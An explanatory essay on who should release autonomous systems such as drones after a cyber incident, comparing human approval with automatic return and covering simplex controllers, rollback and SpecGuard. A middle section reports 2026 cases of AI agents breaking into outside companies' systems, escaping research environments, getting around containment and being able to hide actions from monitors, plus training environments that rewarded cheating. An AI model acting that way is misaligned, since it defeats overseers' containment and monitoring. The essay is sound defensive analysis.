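# Restarting autonomous systems after a cyber incident: human approval or automatic return

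## What happens between a cyber incident and the return to operation

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task with little or no moment-to-moment human control. Survey drones, driverless cars, crewless ships and many spacecraft are examples. All of them can suffer a cyber incident, which here means an event in which an attacker has altered, or may have altered, the system's software, data, sensor readings or commands. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a broader definition from US law that also covers stolen data and blocked services. Altered readings and commands matter most for a machine that moves, because they can cause a crash.

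After a cyber incident, the machine usually suspends its task, and someone or something later has to decide that it may restart. The process has six steps: detection, a hold, removal of the cause, verification, release and a watch period.

### One drone, from alarm to release

Suppose a small drone is photographing farmland in level flight when its altitude reading begins to climb. The flight software descends to compensate, and an undefended drone keeps sinking until it lands. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) work through this attack in *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones*, modelling it on Iran's claim to have forced down a US surveillance drone. In their example, an attacker broadcasts counterfeit satellite-navigation signals. Malicious code in the drone's navigation software could produce the same false reading, and in the first moments the drone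 may have no way to distinguish between the two causes.

Detection software compares the commands the drone has carried out with what the sensor reports. Level flight and a rising altitude are inconsistent, so the software raises an alarm. Such comparisons work because physics ties a machine's readings to one another. However, *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 30 papers, cites research on attacks that no detector will ever catch.

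The alarm starts the hold, in which a system suspends its task and stays in a predefined condition until something releases it. A car parks, a spacecraft enters safe mode, and the drone climbs back to a safe height and circles. In many designs, a simpler backup called a recovery controller flies this manoeuvre. Because the drone's altitude reading is no longer reliable, it uses a "virtual sensor", an altitude that software predicts from a physical model of the drone. Mission planners have to choose the safe places before take-off. The manoeuvre fails if they loaded none or if a chosen place has since become unsafe.

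How to remove the cause depends on what it was. If a transmitter on the ground caused the incident, there may be nothing to delete from the drone, and either the signal has to stop or the drone has to leave the transmitter's range. Restarting the computer clears malicious code that is only in working memory, and according to Burbano, Garg and colleagues in *Online Attack Recovery in Cyber-Physical Systems*, the attacker then loses control at least for a while. Malicious code in permanent storage survives a restart, so technicians have to reinstall the software from a trusted image, a stored copy that they know has not been tampered with.

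Errors can remain in a system after an attack ends. *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (2025) covers cars that coordinate their driving and an attacker who feeds them false data. The values that a car's controller computed from that data remain wrong after the false data stops, so the design overwrites them with values from an unaffected part of the controller before the car returns to its normal mode.

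If removal is incomplete, a system can be compromised again after recovery (reinfection), because malicious code survived or the attacker's way in stayed open. In September 2011 malware turned up on ground computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which US pilots flew Predator and Reaper drones. "We keep wiping it off, and it keeps coming back," a source told Wired magazine (*Virus hits US drone fleet*, 2011). The technology magazine eWeek reported that technicians then resorted to a tool that erased the machines completely. Air Force Space Command (2011), in *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, contradicted much of the press coverage but did not address the failed clean-ups. It said the malware was a common password stealer on ground support computers, separate from the flight controls, and that the Air Force had first detected it on portable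 drives that staff used to carry data between systems. Such drives could easily have reinfected the computers, but the Command did not say that they did.

Verification means checking that the cause of the incident is gone and that the system is sound. The survey drone might compare its navigation receiver's readings with those of its other sensors, or send an attestation, which is a cryptographic report from protected hardware showing what software the drone is running. Some designers leave verification to a person. Burbano and colleagues note that the researchers who developed virtual sensors recommend them as a stopgap until an operator can respond and determine whether the attack has stopped.

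Release is the decision that ends the hold and lets the system return to operation. Research offers much less guidance on release than on the steps before it. The open problems listed by Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues include when the normal controller may take over again and when the drone should ask a human operator for help. Release can also involve more than switching the normal controller back on. In *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026), a drone that patrols with a swarm has returned to its operating area. If it simply resumed its circuit, it might keep missing the others, so it waits in one part of the area until the swarm comes by, and only then synchronises with its normal control software.

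The system then runs under closer observation for a watch period, during which a smaller irregularity is enough to put it back on hold. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes more frequent health checks and shorter intervals between clean restarts whenever the risk of compromise rises. The paper does not specifically discuss systems just released from a hold, but the same settings would suit them.

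### Seconds and days

The drone's climb to a safe height and the search for malicious code happen on very different timescales. In *Request for Information on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan*, submitted to the US government in answer to a September 2024 call, Cardenas distinguishes offline incident response from online recovery. In offline incident response, human analysts collect logs, find the cause, contain the attack, close the vulnerability, remove the threat and restore the system, which takes hours or even days. Online recovery is carried out by control software while the physical process is still running. Cardenas writes that pressure in a chemical reactor may cause an explosion before an analyst understands what is going on, and that a vehicle under attack may run over pedestrians before the remote operator supervising it can step in.

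Other sources give both shorter and longer times. *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* (2021) calls for an onboard agent that responds within seconds or less, for systems that cannot rely on remote help. Nelson and colleagues report that organisations once finished most incident responses within a day or two, but that recovery now often takes weeks or months. Their figure is for whole organisations with many affected computers, so a single drone on a workbench should take less time.

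Finner and colleagues apply the psychological distinction between fast and slow thinking to the same division. Simple rules on board form the fast loop. The slow loop is the security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's networks and may have to make hundreds of decisions during an incident. The fast loop needs very little information to begin a hold. For example, an aircraft can climb and circle when its readings are inconsistent. Ending the hold requires knowledge that traditionally comes from the slow loop, such as how the attacker got in and whether that route is now closed. The dispute over human approval is therefore almost entirely about ending the hold.

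### What counts as recovered

Engineers mostly use "recovery" for the fast part. Lu and colleagues define recovery as a procedure that starts while the system fails some chosen condition and aims to bring it into a state that meets the condition. Keeping it there for a further period is optional. Their example is a car on a road that extends 10 metres to either side of a centre line. The car has recovered once it is stationary on the shoulder, between 9 and 10 metres to one side of the line.

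The survey's definition of recovery covers only physical states. It deliberately excludes the state of the software, because physical states are where injuries and damage occur. By this definition, a drone circling at a safe height has recovered even if malicious code is still in its memory. It has reached its hold, but nobody has yet shown that it is fit for release.

Recovery can also aim for a state closer to or further from normal operation. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, list recovery actions ranging from a brief course correction, through degraded operation at reduced speed or capability, to a halt and finally an abort. They distinguish a halt in a safe state that the system can leave from a safe failure state that it cannot. A circling drone can resume its work on command, but somebody has to fetch a drone that has come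 down by parachute. A designer who chooses a safe failure state therefore partly settles whether release is human or automatic, since a person will be involved regardless of the software's output.

After a cyber incident, a system can be in many states between safe shutdown and normal operation. *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* (2026) counts a system as resilient to the compromise of a given set of devices if it is not disrupted and its loss of performance stays within a tolerance, or if an available countermeasure can bring it back to that condition. If neither is true, the system must go to a safe state or halt.

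A robot experiment in *RobResilience* (2026) applies these tests. One attack slowed the robot's left wheels, which it needed for its task, and another slowed its left arm, which was not critical. The management software neutralised the attack on the wheels and left the arm compromised. The robot finished its task 1.8 seconds late, a degradation of 9 per cent.

### The two errors

Whoever decides whether to release a system can err by returning it to operation while it is still compromised (a wrong release) or by keeping it out of operation when it is clean (a needless hold).

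| Decision | The system is in fact clean | The system is in fact still compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Correct return | Wrong release |
| Continue the hold | Needless hold | Correct hold |

The person or program deciding whether to release the system can't directly observe whether it is still compromised, and has only evidence from checks. With a given set of checks, a stricter pass mark leads to fewer wrong releases but more needless holds. Let p be the probability that the system is still compromised after the checks, W the harm of releasing a compromised system, and H the harm of continuing to hold a clean one. Release has the lower expected harm when p × W is smaller than (1 − p) × H, which means p is below H / (H + W). If a wrong release is 99 times as harmful as a needless hold, the drone should stay on hold until p falls below one in a hundred. As its battery drains, H rises,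 and so does the threshold.

Needless holds carry risks of their own. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that overzealous safety monitors can cause unsafe behaviour in the wider system, just as insensitive ones can. Researchers have mostly neglected this problem. Burbano and colleagues tabulated 14 works on online recovery, 11 of which describe defences that respond to an alarm. In only three of those 11 did the researchers clearly consider what a false alarm does to the system.

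Real cases are also less tidy than the table. The robot with the compromised arm was back at work while an attack on part of it continued, which is strictly a wrong release. Finner and colleagues mention an important radar that stays in service although it is probably compromised, because under acute threat the operation needs the radar more than it needs a clean system. In such cases someone has accepted a known risk, either at the time or in rules written beforehand. A wrong release is more worrying when everybody involved believes it is a correct return.

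### How an attack differs from a fault

A random fault, such as a loose antenna cable, can give the drone the same false altitude as an attacker can. In the first seconds the difference hardly matters, and Finner and colleagues want systems to correct any anomaly quickly, whether or not anyone has classified it as malicious. The difference matters a great deal when the drone is released back into operation, because an attacker, unlike a loose cable, can watch the recovery, wait for it to finish and strike again, or shape the attack to pass the checks. Burbano and colleagues describe "stealthy" attackers, who know how the detector works and do as much damage as they can without setting it off.

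Backup parts lose some of their value for the same reason. Two sensors rarely break at the same time by chance, but an attacker who has found a weakness in one can use it on every identical sensor.

In *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025), Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues model recovery while the attacker is still present. They criticise an earlier method that returns the system to its initial state, because the attacker keeps the same capabilities and the system is as vulnerable as before. Another method assumes that defenders shut the attacker out as soon as they detect the attack. Oliveira and colleagues drop that assumption and consider an attacker who can re-enable commands that the control software has blocked. Any state in which such a command is possible counts as vulnerable. A sound recovery path must end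 in a region without vulnerable or unsafe states and must not pass through any on the way. It must also avoid every point from which events that the software cannot control could lead to a vulnerable or unsafe state. If an uncontrollable event diverts the system, a path with the same properties must exist from wherever it ends up.

With this protection, the more commands an attacker can reach, the more restricted the region in which the system may work afterwards. The paper illustrates this theoretical result with a manufacturing system, but it also applies to the survey drone, which would pass the same transmitter again if it flew home and restarted the same route.

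Much of the recovery literature does not consider such an attacker. Lu and colleagues found that works using a dedicated recovery controller cover only general scenarios in which something has failed and the system needs guiding back to normal, whatever the type of attack. Evidence from faults and outages is therefore a fair guide to how well machines hold and restart, but it poorly predicts how often an attacker would cause a wrong release at restart.

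### Three positions on release

There are three competing views on who or what should end the hold. Under human approval, the system stays on hold until a person has checked the recovery and releases the system. Under automatic return, the system resumes once programmed checks pass, released either by its own software or by other software. Under conditional return, rules set in advance determine which incidents the system may clear by itself and which need a person.

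## The case for holding until a person approves

After an attack, a system's evidence about its own state is less reliable than usual. Supporters of human approval want a person to apply outside evidence and judgement before the system resumes its task. Their several arguments for this each depend on assumptions that do not always hold.

### What a person can add

Malicious code that alters the survey drone's flight software may also alter the release checks if they run on the same computer. A compromised drone would then pass them. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a comparable weakness in OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools) could have used it to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

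This argument assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the attacker can reach the system's checks but not the person's sources of information. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated attack in which malicious code changes a drone's route while a simultaneous attack on the ground station's display hides that the drone is off course. A pilot who relied on that display could approve the drone's return in good faith.

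The attacker may also be waiting for the restart. Crossett's *Resilience in the Face of Cyberattacks* (2019) advises the US military to assume that malicious code is probably "already planted and waiting", and that a system may not stay safe once it starts operating, even far from any enemy. A fixed rule for automatic return helps such an attacker, because anyone who learns the rule knows which checks to pass and roughly when the system will restart. A person can search for a second implant or send a drone home by another route. But operators have to use the hold for such work, since an attacker can usually wait as long as they can. Operators can be predictable too, and Crossett notes that an attack is easier to design if the attacker knows how they will interpret a fault.

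Some facts relevant to a restart never reach the machine. The drone's operator may know that a rescue helicopter has entered the area, or that another fleet with the same navigation software reported an intrusion this morning. In July 2026 a similar warning led the AI company Anthropic to investigate its own models, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the investigation found three intrusions by Anthropic's models. The argument holds only if the approver learns such facts in time, and it is weaker where they could be sent directly to the machine. A fleet operator can transmit a warning about infected software as data, but the state of a rescue is harder to encode.

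A further argument is that a wrong release may kill someone, while a needless hold may lose only an afternoon's photographs. On its own, this difference justifies only a stricter threshold for release, which software could apply as well as a person. Human approval is justified only if the person catches compromised systems that the software would have released. Let a be the probability of a wrong release with automatic checks alone, b the probability when a person also reviews the case, and D the average harm from waiting for the review. With W as before, human approval is justified when (a − b) × W is greater than D. If automatic checks alone would wrongly release two systems in a hundred and a reviewer reduces that to one, W must be more than 100 times D. If the reviewer always agrees with the software, a and b are equal, and even a short wait has no benefit.

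The accountability argument for human approval would apply even if people and software made equally many mistakes. When a named person has released a drone that then crashes, investigators can ask what that person knew and why they accepted the risk. Expecting those questions gives the approver a reason to check carefully. Some safety rules for machinery and reactors already require a deliberate human act before a restart. Under automatic return, the people who wrote and adopted the release rule are still responsible, but human approval also makes someone responsible for the particular decision. This is fair only if the approver had the time, information and authority to refuse, since otherwise the blame shifts to someone who could not have prevented the crash.

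### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A driverless taxi's collision in San Francisco shows how much harm a machine can do when it moves because of a wrong diagnosis, although this was not a cyber incident. The taxi's operator, Cruise, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and in January 2024 published the firm's report with a technical reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

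On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over out of traffic. The car moved off with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping again. One of its side cameras showed her legs from the impact to the final stop, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

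The car was pulling over as a precaution, to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state required of a driverless vehicle that cannot continue its trip safely. This was not a return to service, but the car had already stopped, and it moved again based entirely on how its software interpreted what had happened. A person who looked at the side camera before the car moved could have prevented the dragging.

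The aftermath also shows that a wrong movement can be far more damaging than waiting. Three weeks after the collision, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, and the company soon stopped driverless trips across the United States. The department also held that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, so the collision was not the only reason for the suspension.

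The Cruise collision does not settle whether software or a person should release a stopped vehicle. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision. The change fixed the automatic rule without requiring a person's approval. Advocates of automatic return could reasonably argue that a better rule would have been enough that night. Advocates of human approval can answer that Cruise discovered the flaw in its rule only after a car following it had injured someone.

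### Recovery that changes how a system is used

The University of Virginia's System-Aware Cybersecurity programme, whose researchers included Barry Horowitz, Peter Beling and Inki Kim, made a case for human involvement in recovery. Kim and colleagues argue that operators belong "in-the-loop" because recovering from an attack requires changes to both the technical set-up and the way the crew uses the system. The project's later report, *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), adds that operators may know things that no component of the system can supply, such as the current state of a battlefield or the effect of a changed configuration on other activities.

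In the programme's drone scenario, a single pilot uses small fixed-wing drones to search for injured soldiers after a battle. Each drone can fly for up to an hour, and the casualties need medical help quickly. Malicious code alters a drone's waypoints, the points that define its route. A monitor called Sentinel, which runs on a computer separate from the regular ground control system, detects that the control data are inconsistent. It alerts the pilot, starts an initial automatic response and presents several ways to recover.

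The pilot can reset the navigation software and reload the original flight plan, load a different plan, or steer manually. The pilot can also land the drone, call in a replacement, ignore the alert or abort the mission. For some options, Sentinel predicts the recovery time and the percentage of the drone's functions that will work afterwards, each with a margin of error. Reloading the original plan may be the best technical repair, but it may also send the drone back over ground it has already searched. Whether a slower and more complete recovery is worthwhile depends on how much of the area is left to search and how much battery remains. Software could calculate some of this, but judging how a delay would affect the people on the ground would be harder for it.

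This reasoning supports letting a person choose between recoveries more than it supports a long hold. Sentinel acts before the pilot does, and the pilot may skip testing the repair, although the researchers expect a test to increase the pilot's confidence. Kim and colleagues also report earlier findings that operators without dedicated preparation cannot respond to a cyberattack in time or dependably choose a good recovery. These operators were unfamiliar with attacks, with the recovery technology and with the possibility that an attacker would react to the recovery almost immediately. According to the 2020 report, the project set out to use simulated missions with pilots to test the hypothesis that a pilot and Sentinel together choose better recoveries than either alone.

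### How OpenAI and Anthropic restarted work in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies had to decide when to resume work they had stopped after intrusions by AI agents. Resuming too early would have meant continuing training or tests while the agents could still break out of the environments meant to contain them. Most of what is known about the restarts comes from the companies.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon opened a more restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one by one to determine which could safely resume.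 The company also deactivated and encrypted an internal research prototype that had taken part in the attack, and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI separately paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, more than five weeks after the company disclosed the intrusion. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted because new safety and security requirements were in place, though some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. The intrusion was only part of the reason for these measures. OpenAI had also found early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking capabilities, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)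 quotes the company saying that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

The hold had no fixed end date. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that work would stay stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements. Advocates of human approval want this arrangement, provided that someone who is not under pressure to restart judges whether the requirements have been met.

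A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with effort. The test is still stronger evidence than a checklist, because it could show that the environments were insecure, and at first it did. METR and Redwood Research had separately reported the monitoring weakness described earlier and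 others. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's three intrusions began in a test environment that an outside partner had misconfigured, which let the models reach the internet. Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and briefly stopped its internal ones. Before resuming the internal tests, it installed software that detects an attempt to escape, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. External tests resumed under new practices for partners, who should check the isolation before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close human supervision.

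Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model trains, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending human review, and others pending a better version of the detection software. A later assessment by Anthropic supports such caution because it found that the company's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

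Two other delays at Anthropic are weaker evidence about restarts, because they concerned the start of new training. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes a delay of more than a month to protect the company's models from theft. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes another, of at least six weeks, which Anthropic announced in November. The company said this second delay was independent of any security incident, according to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026).

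In their announcements, the companies say much less about who decided than about how long the pauses lasted. They describe what "we" paused and resumed, but do not name the person or committee that approved each restart. The government does not appear to have had a say. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

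OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, calls for structured safety documentation before any of the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that the guidelines also provide for dissenting opinions and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Training resumed three days after the guidelines were published, but it is not public whether those three people approved it. The restarts are therefore good examples of holding until conditions are met, but they don't clearly show a named person answering for the release.

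### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of human approval object that people often sign whatever the software puts in front of them, and Anthropic's own account supports them. In spring 2026, the company's automated monitors were flagging faulty training environments, including some that rewarded cheating, and a person had to judge each flag. Faults appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer. The reviewers had the same task as someone releasing a drone, although they were not responding to a cyberattack.

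An approver can also follow the procedure perfectly and still establish very little. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, makes this criticism of a pause OpenAI disclosed on 20 July. The company had withdrawn a model from internal use after the model got around its containment, then restored limited access weeks later under new monitoring. It tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity. Its author objects that OpenAI had never published the standard the safeguards had to meet, so outsiders could not tell what result would have kept the model on hold. The author also searched the literature with an AI model's help and found many thresholds for when a developer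 must act, but almost nothing on what must be true before work resumes.

For approval to count, the approver needs a standard written before the results came in and evidence that did not pass through the suspect system. For the survey drone, that evidence could be a radar track from the ground or a report from a separate monitor such as Sentinel. A green light on the drone's own status page is not enough. The evidence should include the suspected entry point, what technicians did to close it, and what the checks did not cover. The approver must also know if the cause is still unknown.

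The person approving a restart must have a real option to refuse. In the University of Virginia's scenario, the pilot could land the drone or send another, so rejecting one recovery did not mean abandoning the search. When OpenAI's monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A release procedure can likewise keep a system on hold if the approver is unsure or does not answer. A record of refusals is one sign that people are using their power to refuse. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the training environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs.

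An approver who is hurt by a delay will find it harder to refuse a restart. If OpenAI's monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex, the company may ask the user to review the action before the task continues, although the user is usually the person who most wants it finished. Companies that approve their own restarts have a similar conflict. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom, and Anthropic's stock-market filing warned that training delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its rivals. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the company's August pause and argued that AI developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, adds that nothing guarantees they will. A fleet operator can reduce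 this pressure by having restarts approved by someone whose pay and targets do not depend on how soon the drones fly again.

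## The case for automatic return

Even an approver who gains nothing from an early restart must be awake, reachable and able to respond quickly enough. Supporters of automatic return think that operators cannot rely on this after an attack. They would have engineers write software that decides when to restart the system, test it beforehand and let it act without human approval.

### Why not wait for a person

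A machine under attack can crash within seconds. For *SpecGuard* (2024), Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman drove a real rover in a straight line past an obstacle. Ten seconds into the run they began falsifying its gyroscope readings, and five seconds later the unprotected rover hit the obstacle. TNO's *Set of ACR development guidelines* (Ali and Fransen, 2025) describes the same problem for computer systems in general, where attackers increasingly automate their work while most defenders still respond at human speed.

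The need for speed alone supports only putting a system on hold automatically. A rover that has stopped beside an obstacle can usually wait for a person to approve its restart. Speed also supports automatic return when the machine has no good place to wait, or when keeping it out of service itself causes harm.

An attacker who jams a drone's satellite navigation may also jam its radio link. *α³-SecBench* (2026), a test suite for drones controlled by language models, includes the mobile network and remote computing services among the seven layers an attacker might target. If only a distant operator can release the drone, whoever cuts the link can keep a clean drone out of service for as long as the jamming lasts. Supporters of human approval can fairly reply that a dead link suggests the attack is still under way, so the drone shouldn't resume its task yet.

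Automatic procedures are also consistent, because fatigue at the end of a shift does not affect them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on software that keeps machines within safe limits, favours simple recovery manoeuvres chosen in advance. Engineers can verify these before use, the onboard computer has less to calculate, and operators find them easier to understand and trust. However, any mistake in a manoeuvre's design is repeated on every vehicle that carries the same software.

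### The simplex architecture

According to Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues, most real-time recovery from attacks builds on the simplex architecture, in which a simple controller can take over from a complicated one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes automatic recovery on a drone. The drone has a normal controller, which performs well but may be too complex to verify, and a recovery controller, which has limited performance but can be tested exhaustively. Both compute commands from the sensor data throughout the flight. A decision module passes the normal controller's commands to the motors until it detects a violation of the drone's safe limits, then switches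 to the recovery controller, which brings the drone back to a safe and controllable state.

The switch has to happen while recovery is still possible. Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at speed v, is a distance d away, and can brake at a rate a. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the recovery controller can save it only if v is no greater than √(2ad). At 8 metres from the wall, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, the limit is 8 metres per second. A drone flying at 10 metres per second at that point has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the collision. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no rule from the smaller set of states from which the recovery controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. In the simplest version, the decision module predicts where the normal controller's next command would take the vehicle and blocks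 the command if the result lies outside the smaller set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common safety margin, based on how much the vehicle's state can change in one time step.

Engineers devised this arrangement to handle faulty software. Designs for attack recovery add an attack detector, which can switch controllers even when the vehicle is far from any wall.

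The condition for switching back varies more. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "unlatched" if the normal controller regains command as soon as the danger has passed. A "latched" system stays with the recovery controller until it meets a separate release condition, which could be a fixed time on the recovery path, arrival at a particular configuration, or a human operator's decision after assessing the problem. The architecture is therefore compatible with all three positions on release. An unlatched system may switch rapidly between controllers near the limit, which can wear out motors and interrupt other equipment. Designers often prevent this by requiring a clear margin of safety before the switch back.

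Simplex can also support automatic return when operators do not know whether the normal controller is clean. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a properly assured safety mechanism keeps the vehicle safe whatever the normal controller commands. Malicious code that survives in the normal controller could waste the battery or photograph the wrong field, but the decision module would overrule it before it flew the drone into a wall. This reduces W, the harm of a wrong release. If W falls from 99 times the harm of a needless hold to 9 times, the highest acceptable probability of compromise at release rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

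This is probably the best argument for automatic return, but the decision module can enforce only the limits that engineers wrote down. A drone that films a military base from permitted airspace may break none of them. The guarantee in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) also applies only to systems whose recovery controller and decision module execute correctly. Lu and colleagues note that an early design for restarting a compromised controller assumes intact sensors.

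### Rollback, virtual sensors and deadlines

The basic design fails when sensor readings are false, because both controllers and the decision module rely on those readings. Researchers have developed several ways to regain control, but all of them must cope with the detection delay, the time between the start of an attack and the alarm. During that delay, the normal controller acts on false readings and may steer the system towards danger.

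In rollback, the software takes the last trustworthy estimate of the vehicle's position and motion saved before the attack, then uses a physical model and the commands sent since then to calculate where the vehicle must be now. This works only if the saved estimates reach back to before the attack began. If the software keeps 20 seconds of history and an attack goes undetected for 30, every saved estimate may be false. Dash and colleagues, who use rollback in SpecGuard, rely on the attack detector to keep corrupted estimates out of the saved history.

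A longer delay also requires more predictions, and their errors accumulate. Suppose the model makes ten predictions a second, each with a typical error of 5 centimetres. If the errors are random and independent, the total error grows with the square root of the number of predictions and reaches about half a metre after 10 seconds. If the errors are all in the same direction, the total is 5 metres.

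A virtual sensor, like the one that supplied the survey drone's altitude, replaces a suspect reading with a model's prediction while the normal controller keeps running. The prediction must start from an accurate estimate, so either the detector must react before false readings corrupt the estimate, or rollback must supply an earlier one. The attack also has to end before the prediction drifts too far. *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Burbano and colleagues, 2024) describes virtual sensors as easy to implement and needing little computing power, but lacking strong guarantees of safety or timing.

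Deadline-based recovery is meant to provide such guarantees. After the alarm, the software works out which states the vehicle could reach, given assumed limits on wind, sensor noise and errors in the model. It then calculates the deadline for getting the vehicle out of danger and searches for a series of commands that would bring it to a safe region in time. Detection delay uses up part of that time. The unprotected rover crashed five seconds after the attack began, so a detector that took four seconds would have left one second for the rescue. Cautious assumptions shorten the deadline further, sometimes so much that the software stops without finding a solution.

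Zhang and colleagues avoid this by looking for the commands most likely to reach the safe region quickly, instead of requiring certainty. Their software makes a new plan at every step and carries out only its first command. They prove that the method works when the safe region is a strip, such as all heights between two limits. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues describe drone tests in which the method reached a safe height faster than a virtual-sensor method and an earlier deadline-based one. It did slightly better when it could use the sensors that were not under attack.

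"Recovery" here means reaching a safe state. Zhang and colleagues explicitly put safety before completing the original mission, and their algorithm stops once the vehicle is most likely to be in the safe region or time has run out. It does not test whether the attack is over.

Small differences in recovery time can matter a great deal. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates an attack on three connected subsystems that must together keep an average temperature above a threshold. Two of them recover in 0.0116 seconds, but the third, which needs 0.140 seconds, fails to recover, and the average falls below the threshold. Even when recovery is fast enough, the design's guarantee requires a minimum gap between rounds of attacks, and a patient attacker may not leave one.

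### SpecGuard

Dash and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia, designed SpecGuard to let a drone or rover finish its mission on time while an attack continues. They say earlier methods prevent an immediate crash but ignore the other limits in the vehicle's flight plan. In one of their simulated flights, an earlier recovery system stopped a drone from crashing but then flew it at 15 metres, below the plan's minimum of 25.

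SpecGuard is a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers first translated 12 common autopilot limits into formal rules, such as staying more than 5 metres from obstacles, remaining inside a permitted area and reaching each waypoint within a set time. They then trained the controller with a reward that changed gradually as the vehicle came closer to breaking a rule. Without an attack, the violation rate was zero with this reward, compared with about 25 per cent with a simpler reward that recorded only whether each rule was kept or broken. In a second round of training, SpecGuard flew against a program that chose the timing and strength of attacks and was rewarded whenever SpecGuard failed.

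The researchers preferred a version that stays in the background until it is needed. An attack detector detects the attack, a diagnostic tool identifies the false sensor, and rollback supplies a new estimate of the vehicle's state, which SpecGuard uses to steer. A switch returns control to the normal controller once the detector no longer reports an attack. The return is fully automatic, although this is the only check before control is returned.

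False alarms seem to do little damage in this design. When the researchers deliberately triggered them in 500 simulated missions without an attack, SpecGuard broke none of the rules.

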